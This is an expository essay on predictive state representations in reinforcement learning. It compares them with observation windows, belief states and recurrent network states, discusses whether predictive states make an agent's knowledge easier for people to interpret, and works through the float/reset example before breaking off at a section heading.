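# Predictive state representations: building an agent's state from observable predictions, and whether that makes its knowledge easier to interpret

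## Why an agent needs an internal state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents, which are programs or robots that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, observes what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical signal called the reward. Most agents cannot sense everything that bears on their choices, so they use an internal state, a running summary of what has happened so far, to decide how to act. One proposal, the predictive state representation (PSR), builds this summary from the probabilities of what the agent would observe if it took certain actions. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, gave the idea its first specific form for systems that involve both chance and actions. They offered it as an alternative to two established kinds of state: a record of recent observations, and a probability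 distribution over hidden states of the world. A third kind, now very common, is the hidden vector of a recurrent neural network.

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at that step alone, such as a camera image or a single screen of a video game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a good policy produces a large total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting less than earlier ones.

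The simplest theory of this loop, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the agent can see the present situation in full, and that the next situation and reward depend only on the present situation and the agent's action. An agent in an MDP needs no memory, because nothing in the past could improve its choice.

Real sensors rarely give an agent all the information it needs to choose an action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. Its wheels slip, its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction, and it may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without knowing whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. In a simpler version with only those two floors and identical corridors, the robot's charger is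 to the left of a certain junction on the fourth floor and to the right on the seventh. The camera image at the junction is the same on both floors, so a robot that follows a fixed rule based on the image alone will always turn the wrong way on one of them. Choosing at random would help a little, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness improves memoryless policies, which otherwise tend to get stuck in loops. But a robot that kept track of its last lift ride would know which floor it was on and turn the correct way.

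An agent's current observation can leave out even what happened a moment ago. In the video game Pong, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

### History and agent state

An agent's history is the full sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. The history contains all the information available from the agent's own stream of data, but it is a poor basis for choosing actions because it gets longer at every step and never repeats. An agent that treated each history as a new situation would never meet the same situation twice, so it could learn nothing from experience.

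The agent therefore keeps a summary of its history, called the agent state, and acts on it. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines this state by how the agent maintains it. The agent starts with some initial state, and at each step it uses an update function *u* to compute the new state, *z′ = u(z, a, o)*, from the old state *z*, the action *a* it just took and the observation *o* that followed. The agent never has to reread its history, but it loses any information that *u* does not carry forward.

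An agent's state summarizes its history without losing anything useful for prediction if any two histories that lead to the same state give the same probabilities for the next observation, whichever action the agent takes. A state with this property is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The condition covers only the next step, but the update rule extends it to all later ones. Two histories that share a state still share a state after the same action and observation, so their predictions for the following step also agree, and the same reasoning applies to sequences of any length.

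An agent can sometimes act well without a state that predicts observations as well as the full history does. Sinha and Mahajan call an agent's state an "information state" if it is enough to compute the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of the agent's own next state. An agent with an information state can discard the history and still earn as much reward as any policy could. A state that predicts observations as well as the history does always meets the requirement about the next state, but a state can meet that requirement without predicting observations that well. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching its charger can discard everything it saw of the weather through the windows without losing any reward, but then its state can't be used to find out whether it was raining.

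### The last k observations

The most direct way to build an agent state is to keep the last *k* observations and actions and discard the rest. This is called a *k*-order history by theorists and frame stacking by practitioners. DQN, the network that made deep reinforcement learning well known by playing Atari games, took the last four video frames as input, which was enough to show the motion of the ball in a game like Pong. According to *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), the Atari games tested were in effect fully observable from four frames, and the experimenters had to make Pong flicker to get a partially observable version.

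Each part of such a state gets its meaning from the data. The third slot, for example, holds the camera image from three steps ago, and nobody has to interpret it or supply a theory of the environment. Learning is also simple, because the agent can count what came next after each distinct window. Littman and colleagues concede that in practice history-based methods often work much better than methods that assume hidden states, even on small problems.

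An agent that remembers only a fixed window of recent steps loses whatever happened before it. "Predictive Representations of State" gives a small system that no such window can capture exactly. The system has five cells in a row. The action *float* moves it one cell left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would move past an end, and *reset* moves it to the rightmost cell. The sensor delivers 1 when the agent resets from the rightmost cell and 0 at every other step. The probability that a reset will deliver 1 depends on how many times the agent has floated since the last reset, which it can't tell once floats fill the window. The probability is 1 after no floats, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it keeps falling towards 0.2.

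An agent with a four-step window has four floats and four zeros in it after four floats, and exactly the same after six. The correct probabilities are 0.375 after four floats and 0.3125 after six, but the agent can't tell which applies. A longer window has the same problem after more floats, although the error shrinks as the window grows because the probabilities level off. The robot's lift ride is a harder case, because which floor it is on matters just as much five hundred steps after the ride as five steps after it, and once the ride has dropped out of the window the robot has to guess the floor again.

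Long windows are also hard to learn from. With four actions and ten possible observations, each extra step multiplies the number of possible windows by forty, so a window of five steps has about a hundred million possible contents, most of which an agent that learns by counting will never see.

### Belief states

The older theoretical answer starts from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose states are hidden from the agent. The designer specifies the hidden states, the actions, the rewards and the possible observations, together with two sets of probabilities. The transition probability *T(s, a, s′)* is the chance that action *a* takes the environment from hidden state *s* to hidden state *s′*. The observation probability *O(s′, a, o)* is the chance that the agent then receives observation *o*. For the office robot, the hidden states are places in the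 building.

The agent cannot know which hidden state it is in, but it can keep a probability for each possible state, given its history. This list of probabilities is the belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the simpler option of keeping only the most probable state because it discards the agent's uncertainty, which ought to affect what it does. For example, stopping to read a sign on the wall may help a robot that is lost, but it wastes time if the robot already knows where it is.

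After each step the agent revises the belief state in three moves. It works out where the action would probably have taken it from each place it might have been. It then multiplies the probability of each place by how likely the actual observation would be there. Finally it rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and as a formula it reads

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

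where *b* is the old belief state, *b′* the new one, and the denominator does the rescaling.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal and looks distinctive, while the other three cells look alike. The actions, EAST and WEST, each work with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the agent the opposite way. An agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4, so the belief state, with the cells in order, is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

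The agent goes EAST. Before it looks, the probabilities are about 0.067 for cell 1, 0.300 for cell 2, 0.333 for cell 3 (the goal) and 0.300 for cell 4. It then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3, and rescaling the other probabilities gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). It goes EAST again and still sees no goal, and the belief state becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Although both observations looked the same as the one in the starting cell, the agent is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, against the eastern wall. If it had kept only the latest observation, it would know only that it was not at the goal.

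If the model is correct, the belief state is a sufficient statistic. It has a fixed size and can retain information about a past event indefinitely. For example, a robot that saw the floor number in the lift can keep assigning a high probability to the fourth floor for as long as it stays there. The belief state is also very easy for a person to read, because a number such as 0.736 is simply the probability that the agent is in a particular place, in this case cell 4.

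But it means that only because a designer drew the map and numbered the cells. The sensors never output "cell 4". Updating the belief state also requires the right values of *T* and *O*, which is the main reason Sinha and Mahajan consider it unavailable to an agent that has to learn without a model. Their other objection is that the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of hidden states. The case against designer-defined state starts by asking whether an agent could learn the hidden states for itself, and what it means to rest its knowledge on things it never observes.

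### Recurrent networks

In most current systems, training determines what the state contains. A recurrent neural network keeps a vector of often hundreds of numbers, and at every step it computes a new vector from the old one and the latest input. Training adjusts the weights of that computation so that the agent's actions earn more reward. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats this as one case of a general "memory model" that compresses a trajectory into a hidden state. Earlier work usually used classical recurrent networks. More recent work also uses structured state space models, which update their hidden vector linearly, and transformers, which process a stretch of past inputs together.

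No designer decides what each number in this vector stands for, and unlike the frames in a window, the numbers are not copies of anything the sensors delivered. Researchers can sometimes find a meaning after training. In the flickering Pong experiments of *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, the network received one frame at a time. The experimenters searched its recurrent layer and found individual units that responded when the agent missed the ball, or when the ball bounced off a paddle or a wall. Nothing in the training required such units to exist, and finding a few of them does not show what the other units do.

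*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) reports the standard theoretical interpretation of the whole vector, which is that the network approximates the belief state because good control requires it. *Belief Memory* (2026) extends this interpretation to agents that write to an external memory and query it with each new observation. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) give the interpretation some exact support in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. They construct a linear recurrent update that reproduces the logits of the belief state, which the softmax function converts into probabilities, for a hidden Markov model (roughly, a POMDP without actions) in which each hidden state has only one possible successor. When transitions are only nearly deterministic, a second construction identifies the hidden state with an error close to zero. Both results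 extend to systems with actions, provided that the update can change with the action.

That result shows what a recurrent state can hold. It does not establish that a network trained for reward will hold it, let alone in a form that would let a person pick out "fourth floor" in the trained vector. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) criticizes the hidden state of a recurrent network as opaque, and splits the state of RWKV, a recurrent architecture, into an estimate and a separate measure of uncertainty. Each part then has a defined role, but neither is tied to anything a person could name, such as a floor or a charger.

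### Two questions

The state that people can read most easily needs a designer to supply its meaning, while the state that needs the least from a designer has parts with no particular meaning. A window of past observations avoids both problems, but it forgets anything that happened before the window. Predictions of future observations seem to avoid all three problems. Like the window, they are made up of things the sensors can observe, and like the belief state, they can preserve information about an old event indefinitely. Instead of storing "I am on the fourth floor", the robot at the junction could store a high probability of seeing the charger if it turns left.

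In the slides for his talk *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton argues for defining state entirely in terms of an agent's experience, meaning its sensations and actions. He also concedes that experience is low-level, private and hard to talk about, and that public terms such as objects and places serve humans better for everything except, perhaps, creating AI. If he is right on both counts, defining state this way would make knowledge easier for an agent to learn but could make it harder for people to understand.

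Can predictions replace the state that a designer defines? And if they can, does that help people understand what the agent knows?

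## Deciding what the state should be made of

For decades, AI designers built a program's state out of statements about the outside world. A standard textbook example is a planning program that stacks three toy blocks. The designer describes the starting position with propositions such as *On(BlockC, BlockA)*, meaning that block C is on block A, and describes the goal as A on B and B on C. The program searches for moves that turn the first description into the second. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

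Nothing in such a program ties *On(BlockC, BlockA)* to an actual block. In his lecture on sensorimotor experience, Sutton points out that most early problem-solving programs had no sensors and never carried out their solutions. If block C had fallen on the floor before the program started, the program would have produced the same plan, and only a person looking at the table could have noticed the mistake. With a camera added, software can convert an image into *On(BlockC, BlockA)*, but a person still has to notice when the conversion is wrong.

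Sutton calls a state "objective" if its variables stand for things in the external world, and he counts the belief state as objective. His alternative is "experiential" state, which summarizes the agent's past sensations and actions to help it predict and control later ones. A window of video frames, the hidden vector of a recurrent network and a PSR are all experiential.

### Who corrects the mistakes

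Sutton's reason for preferring experiential state goes back to some short notes on maintaining a machine's knowledge. In a note dated 12 November, Sutton (2001) asks whether people or the machine should correct the errors that any large body of knowledge contains. People usually do it, because fixing an error by hand is easier than building a machine that can find it. But a system that depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

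Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) turned this into what he called the Verification Principle, that an AI system can build up and maintain its knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". His main example is chess. Many early chess programs relied on hand-written rules for which moves to make in which kinds of position. Each new rule interacted with the old ones in unexpected ways, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched ahead soon beat them, because search lets a program check a move by examining the positions it leads to.

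A program can be able to verify only part of its knowledge. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, checked its moves by searching ahead, but it could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it could not assess. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring formula. Outside games, the effects of actions are uncertain too. Sutton asks whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes a bagel there, and complains that designers almost always entered such answers by hand.

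### The chair and the doorway

A designer can easily write down that going down a floor leads to the lunchroom. To check this, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, going down them and recognizing the lunchroom. It also needs a separate test of whether it has arrived, which Sutton (2001), in a note of 14 November, says designers typically leave out. Robots of the time could recognize doorways and act on what they recognized. But if a robot couldn't get through something it had labelled a doorway, it kept recognizing doorways in the same way unless a person intervened.

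Sutton's other example is a chair. A robot with a visual chair detector has knowledge that is connected to its sensors, but it still relies on people to say which things are chairs. If the robot also has a routine for trying to sit and a way to measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without help. It then learns to detect what Sutton calls a "sittable thing", which is not quite what people mean by a chair, because it includes a low wall and excludes a chair from a doll's house.

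Sutton describes the visual chair detector as grounded but not verifiable. In an earlier note, he used "grounded" in a stronger sense that includes being verifiable. Sutton (2000) proposed that much of what people know consists of predictions, each of which specifies a starting state, a way of behaving and an outcome that ends the wait. For example, if you go to the street corner at noon and stay there, a bus will come by one o'clock. You can check this by going there and waiting until one, without anyone having to interpret anything. The stronger sense is the one that matters for predictive state. In this sense, a quantity is grounded if its definition refers only to observations and actions available to the agent, so that experience can confirm or refute it.

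The office robot can check its prediction about the charger by turning left at the junction and seeing whether the charger appears. One turn can't show that a probability of 0.9 was wrong, but over many left turns the robot can count how often the charger appeared after a prediction of 0.9. It learns nothing about the prediction when it turns right.

A belief state is harder to classify than Sutton's division suggests. A POMDP also gives probabilities for observations, and an agent can check those in the same way. If they keep turning out wrong, something in the model is wrong. But the agent can't check the designer's labels. Suppose the designer of the four-cell corridor swaps the names "cell 1" and "cell 4" everywhere in the model, including the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the starting belief. Every prediction about what the agent will see stays the same,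 so the agent can't learn from any observation which naming is correct.

### Cyc and the symbol grounding problem

In the note of 14 November, Sutton contrasts his proposal with what he calls "database AI". The best-known example is Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to write down a vast amount of knowledge in a formal database. Such databases hold facts like "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" or "a canary is a kind of bird". Their builders accept that people will maintain the knowledge, and design special notations and tools for understanding it, finding it and keeping it correct. According to Sutton, a major difficulty is getting everyone who enters facts to use the same categories and mean the same things by them.

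Sutton calls this the antithesis of what he wants, an AI that maintains its own representations, "perhaps different from those of others". He is right that a database cannot find out whether birds have wings. But the database builders were trying to make knowledge that people could read, and he offers no other way to do that.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared a program that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to categories that the system can pick out with its senses, and building the rest by combining them. A system that can recognize horses and stripes could then understand "zebra" as a horse with stripes.

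Harnad and Sutton agree that a symbol does not get its meaning from other symbols alone. But Harnad wanted to explain how a symbol could mean something to the system itself, while Sutton wanted the system to notice when it had applied the symbol wrongly. A detector that reliably picked out chairs would solve much of Harnad's problem, but it would fail Sutton's test if only a person could correct its mistakes. Harnad's approach also keeps symbols that a person can read, such as "zebra", whereas a predictive state doesn't need to contain any such symbols.

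### Learning, checking and understanding

The case for predictive state combines three claims: that the agent can learn such a state more easily, that the agent can check it, and that people can understand it. None of these guarantees the others. Training can produce a useful hidden vector in a recurrent network, but the agent can't check any single number in it, because no number has a stated meaning. A person can understand Cyc's entry about Springfield, even though Cyc can't check it. And an agent could check a prediction about forty consecutive camera images even if no person could make sense of the prediction.

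Sutton's argument in the 2001 notes is about checking. He discusses learning briefly in his 2000 note, where he says that predictions suit automatic learning because a machine can compare them with what happens. That is a good reason to expect predictive states to be learnable, but only experiments can show whether they are.

The notes contain no argument that people would understand such a state better, and the point about scale suggests they might understand it less. Sutton objects that knowledge people have to maintain can never grow beyond what they can monitor and understand, and he quotes the slogan "Never program anything bigger than your head". If a machine checks its own knowledge, that knowledge can grow beyond what people understand. Silver and Sutton (2025) come close to conceding this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience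 to overtake those that learn from human data, and they warn that leaving human ways of thinking behind "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret".

There is still some reason to hope that people could read a predictive state, since each number in it is the probability of an exactly defined outcome, though that outcome may not be what a person wants to know about. In the five-cell system of Littman and colleagues, someone told that a reset will deliver 1 with probability 0.375 would still have to work out where the agent is. How well people can do this is an empirical question.

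### What the designer still decides

A designer who does not define hidden states still chooses the agent's sensors and actions, and usually chooses which predictions it makes. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) note that predictions had proved useful in controlling bionic limbs and in laser welding, but that engineers had specified by hand what each system predicted and how it used the predictions. They say it was largely unknown how an agent could make these choices itself.

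A general complaint about agents is that designers build things into them. Sutton responds that all of an agent's knowledge is about experience, and that it doesn't matter whether the agent learned it from experience. On this view, a designer may choose the questions as long as experience determines the answers. I think a designer's choice of question can't by itself make the answer false.

 A poorly chosen test wastes the agent's effort, whereas a wrongly drawn map gives it false beliefs.

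Checking an answer also requires a standard, and Kearney and Pilarski show that accuracy alone is a poor one. They trained two predictions of the elbow angle of a robotic arm, about two and a half seconds ahead, while a person operated it. Both predictions had the same target and used the same learning method, and differed only in the features computed from the sensors. One prediction rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other followed the current angle, yet had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. An agent that chose between them by error would have kept the one that didn't anticipate changes in the angle. The error measure may be more to blame than the idea of self-checking, but someone would still have to choose a better measure, and so far designers have done that.

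### Human knowledge as a starting point

Another objection is that human concepts took a very long time to develop, so it would be wasteful to make an agent start without them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this objection when he interviewed Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel argued that language models trained on human text have a good prior, or reasonable set of initial beliefs, so they can get some answers right from the start and then improve through experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders.

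Sutton replied that an agent's knowledge should be about its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, because the agent can test it against that stream. He said a language model predicts what a person would say and doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. He didn't think its knowledge could serve as a prior, because he saw no fact about the right thing to say that a prior could be about. He accepted that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge and add scalable learning later, but said that in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and lose to those who never relied on it.

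The practical warning is more persuasive than the argument about priors. A system that writes a program can test it by running it, wherever its first guess came from. Sutton seems to accept this. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he counted AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, a programming tool, among the systems capable of true discovery, because they can evaluate what they produce. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He still asks what keeps the knowledge correct. He answers that, in a large language model, people made sure of it during training and then froze the result. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that maintain their knowledge themselves.

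This leaves room for a compromise in which people supply a concept and the agent revises it. A robot could start with a human-labelled chair detector and correct it by sitting on things. As the detector got better at predicting what can be sat on, its label would become less reliable, because the robot would also call a low wall a "chair". Concepts that agents form for themselves may have no labels. Javed compares them to the abstractions of elite athletes, who have peculiar private terms for what they do and sometimes no term for it.

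### Quine's objection

Defining meaning by possible observations is an old idea in philosophy. Under the verification theory of meaning, a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it by experience. W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) is the best-known attack on the assumptions behind this theory.

Quine's main example is Rudolf Carnap, who tried to rebuild statements about the physical world from immediate experience and logic. Carnap's method assigned qualities, such as colours, to points in space and time so as to give the simplest world that fitted a person's experience. Quine objected that this gives a rule for accepting that a quality is at a certain point, but no translation of "is at" into the language of experience. Each assignment depends on how well the whole picture fits together, and it can change with further experience. He concluded that we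 test statements about the external world against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When an observation conflicts with what we believe, we can give up any of several beliefs, or even dismiss the observation as a hallucination.

Sutton's doorway example has this problem. If a robot fails to get through, the thing may not have been a doorway, but the door may also have been locked or the robot's wheels may have slipped. The failure shows that something was wrong, but not which belief to change.

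This does more damage to stronger claims for predictive state, and Sutton makes a very strong one in his lecture. He reasons that agents get information about the world only through their sensors and affect it only through their actions, and concludes that "everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience". The conclusion does not follow. An astronomer learns about a distant star only through a telescope, but the star's temperature is not a fact about the telescope. Quine would accept that all our evidence comes through the senses and still deny that statements about stars or blocks translate into statements about sensations. Sutton admits to "quite a gap" between predictions of experience and facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris.

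A PSR depends on a much weaker claim, that predictions of observations can serve as a state. It doesn't have to translate *On(BlockC, BlockA)*, because it can leave the proposition out. Its tests refer to the commands the agent sends and the readings its sensors return. If the agent predicts a reading of 1 and gets 0, the prediction is wrong even if the 0 was a hallucination, because the prediction was only about the reading.

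Quine's point still applies inside the model, however. An agent computes many predictions from the same learned parameters, so when one prediction fails, it could correct the error by changing any of several parameters. A learning algorithm divides the correction among them by a fixed rule, which lets learning proceed but may change the wrong parameter.

Quine also held that the purpose of our conceptual scheme is to predict future experience from past experience, which is close to Sutton's view. But he thought that physical objects belong in the scheme because they make this prediction easier, even though nobody can define them in terms of experience. If he was right, an agent that set out only to predict its sensor readings might do best by inventing something like objects. Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue in *Making Meaning* that predictions alone won't give an agent objects, since a robot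 that predicts bumping into a wall still can't tell that it is the same wall it hit a hundred steps ago.

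## Writing a state as predictions of tests

Predictions can serve as a state only if a short list of them determines all the others. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 4 one-step tests, 1,024 five-step tests, and infinitely many longer ones, so an agent can't store a separate probability for each. The theory of PSRs shows when a small set of predictions is enough and how to compute every other prediction from it.

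A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, written *a₁o₁a₂o₂…*. Its prediction, *p(t | h)*, is the probability of getting those observations in that order if the agent takes those actions after history *h*. The office robot's prediction about its charger is for a one-step test, in which it turns left and sees the charger. In a two-step test, it might turn left and see an empty corridor, then go forward and see the charger. Each prediction assumes that the robot takes the test's actions, so it stays the same when the robot changes its policy, such as how often it turns left.

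Core tests are a set of tests whose predictions are enough to compute the prediction of any other test, whatever has happened so far. The vector of their predictions, *p(h)*, is the predictive state.

### Actions without chance, and chance without actions

The idea of a test comes from work on deterministic machines. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire studied environments in which every action has a fixed result, so a test either succeeds or fails. Each of their tests is a sequence of actions followed by a single sensation. They treat two tests as equivalent if both give the same result from every state, and call the number of non-equivalent tests the environment's diversity.

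One of their examples is a register of bits. The robot sees only the leftmost bit, and it can rotate the register left, rotate it right, or flip the bit it sees. A ten-bit register has 1,024 states but only 20 non-equivalent tests, one for each bit and one for each bit's opposite. Rotating right and looking reveals the last bit. So does rotating left, flipping, rotating right twice and looking, even though it leaves the register altered. The robot can keep track of the register by storing 20 true-or-false values and copying them around after each action. After it rotates left, for example, "look now" takes the value that "rotate left, then look" had before.

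Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, describe PSRs as the probabilistic counterpart of this method, which they trace to Bainbridge's 1977 work.

Diversity can also be far larger than the number of states. Rivest and Schapire construct an environment with *n* states in which every subset of the states has its own test, so there are 2ⁿ tests, or over a billion for 30 states.

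Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, modeled streams of observations that involve chance but no actions. Each possible observation has its own matrix. When an observation arrives, the model multiplies its state vector by that observation's matrix and rescales the result. Jaeger showed that any process these models can describe has a model in which every entry of the state vector is the probability of a specific set of future observations. He called such models "interpretable". Littman and colleagues included both actions and chance in their models.

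### The linear PSR

In a PSR of the most general kind, the rule for getting from the core predictions to any other prediction can be any function at all. Littman and colleagues concentrate on the linear PSR, in which every rule is a weighted sum:

$$p(t \mid h) = p(h)\cdot m_t$$

Here *m_t* is a list of weights, one for each core test. Each test *t* has its own list, which is the same for every history.

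The update follows from the definition of conditional probability. Suppose the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, so that its history grows from *h* to *hao*. The new prediction for core test *tᵢ* is the old prediction for "*a*, *o*, then all of *tᵢ*", divided by the old prediction for "*a*, *o*" alone:

$$p_i(hao) = \frac{p(ao\,t_i \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)} = \frac{p(h)\cdot m_{ao\,t_i}}{p(h)\cdot m_{ao}}$$

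The numerator and denominator are both predictions of tests, so the agent can compute them from its current predictive state. Like the rescaling in the belief update, the division removes the futures that the observation has just ruled out.

A complete linear PSR therefore consists of the core tests, an initial predictive state, and weights. Each pair of an action and an observation needs one list of weights for the pair itself and one for each test formed by the pair followed by a core test. With five core tests, that makes six lists of five weights, or 30 numbers per pair, none of which refers to a hidden state.

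### From a belief state to a predictive state

To show that core tests exist, and how many an agent needs, Littman and colleagues start from a POMDP with *n* hidden states. For any test *t*, they write down the probability that it succeeds from each hidden state. This column of *n* numbers is the test's outcome vector, *u(t)*. They build it from the end of the test backwards. The empty test succeeds with probability 1 from everywhere, and putting one more step *ao* in front of a test *t* gives

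$$u(ao\,t)_s = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s', o \mid s, a)\; u(t)_{s'}$$

In words, the agent starts in state *s* and takes action *a*. For each state *s′* where it might land, we multiply the chance of landing there and observing *o* by the chance that the rest of the test succeeds from there, then add up the results.

Setting the outcome vectors of the core tests side by side gives the outcome matrix *U*, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test. An agent that is unsure of the hidden state has to average over its belief state *b(h)*, so

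$$p(h) = b(h)\,U$$

Multiplying *b(h)* by *U* turns a belief state into a predictive state and removes the designer's labels. Swapping the names of two cells in the four-cell corridor reorders the entries of *b(h)* and the rows of *U* in the same way, so their product does not change.

### How many tests are enough

A new test adds nothing to the state if its column is a weighted sum of columns already in *U*, because its prediction is then the same weighted sum of the existing tests' predictions, whatever the agent believes. The state therefore needs only tests whose columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

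Littman and colleagues' search starts with the one-step tests and keeps those with independent columns. It then puts each possible step in front of each kept test, and keeps any longer test whose column is independent of those already kept. It stops when no extension adds a test.

The search must stop with at most *n* tests, because each column has *n* entries and at most *n* columns of that length can be linearly independent. None of the tests is longer than *n* steps, since each is either a one-step test or one step longer than another test on the list.

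The search only examines one-step extensions of the tests it keeps, but none of the infinitely many longer tests has an independent column. Suppose the column for some test *t* is a weighted sum of the columns for the kept tests *t₁*, *t₂* and so on. Putting the step *ao* in front of each test applies the same linear operation to every column, so the column for *aot* is a weighted sum of the columns for *aot₁*, *aot₂* and so on, with the same weights. The search stopped because the columns for all these extensions were weighted sums of kept columns, so the column for *aot* is one too. Since the column for every one-step test is a weighted sum of kept columns, and any longer test can be built by adding steps in front one at a time, the same is true of every test.

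It follows that *u(t) = U m_t* for every test, with some list of weights *m_t*. Then

$$p(t \mid h) = b(h)\,u(t) = b(h)\,U\,m_t = p(h)\cdot m_t$$

and the weights don't depend on the history, which is what a linear PSR requires. This is the theorem of 2001: any environment that a finite POMDP can describe has a linear PSR with no more core tests than the smallest such POMDP has hidden states.

The proof requires a complete POMDP, including its hidden states. It therefore shows that a small predictive state exists, but leaves open whether an agent could find one from its own experience. Littman and colleagues claimed no more than this. They called PSRs a "non-inferior alternative" to POMDPs and left it to later work to show any practical advantage.

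### The float/reset system, worked through

The five-cell system for which the fixed window failed is a good example. The float action, *f*, makes the agent drift at random and always produces the observation 0. The reset action, *r*, moves the agent to cell 5, at the right-hand end, and produces 1 only if the agent was already there.

There are four one-step tests. The test *f0* (float and observe 0) always succeeds, so its column is all ones. The test *f1* never succeeds, so its column is all zeros and adds nothing. The test *r0* succeeds from every cell except cell 5. The column for *r1* is the *f0* column minus the *r0* column, so it is not independent. The search keeps *f0* and *r0*, and then finds three more by putting floats in front of *r0*. The outcome matrix is:

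| Agent's cell | *f0* | *r0* | *f0r0* | *f0f0r0* | *f0f0f0r0* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 5 (right end) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

For example, *f0r0* succeeds if the agent floats and then observes 0 when it resets. From cell 4, half the floats lead to cell 3, where a reset gives 0, and half lead to cell 5, where it gives 1, so the entry is 0.5. The search stops at five tests because five cells allow at most five independent columns.

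Just after a reset the agent is certainly in cell 5, so its predictive state is the bottom row of the table, (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.625). Now it floats and observes 0. The divisor in the update is the prediction for *f0*, which is always 1, so there is no rescaling to do. Most of the entries simply move along. The new prediction for *r0* is the old prediction for *f0r0*, because "reset after this float" is the same experiment as "float, then reset" was a moment ago. In the same way, the new *f0r0* is the old *f0f0r0*, and the new *f0f0r0* is the old *f0f0f0r0*. The new *f0f0f0r0* would have to come from a test with four floats, which is not on the list, so the agent computes it as a weighted sum:

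$$0.25\,p(f0) - 0.0625\,p(r0) + 0.75\,p(f0f0r0)$$

After the first float this gives 0.25 − 0 + 0.375 = 0.625. After the second it gives 0.25 − 0.03125 + 0.46875 = 0.6875. (The published paper attaches the weights 0.25 and −0.0625 to *r0* and *f0r0* instead. With those labels the result after the first float would be about 0.34, which is wrong.)

| Floats since the last reset | *f0* | *r0* | *f0r0* | *f0f0r0* | *f0f0f0r0* |
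|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.727 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6875 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.752 |

A four-step window cannot distinguish four floats from six, but their predictive states differ in every entry except the first. The probability that a reset gives 1 is *p(f0) − p(r0)*, which correctly gives 0.375 after four floats and 0.3125 after six. If the agent keeps floating, the reset entries all slowly approach 0.8, the only value that the weighted sum leaves unchanged, so the probability that a reset gives 1 falls towards 0.2. A reset returns the state to the top row of the table, whichever observation it gives.

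Because *U* is square here and its columns are independent, it can be inverted to compute the probabilities of the five cells from the five predictions. A person who has the matrix can therefore translate the state into positions, though the agent never needs to do so.

### Can the state be smaller?

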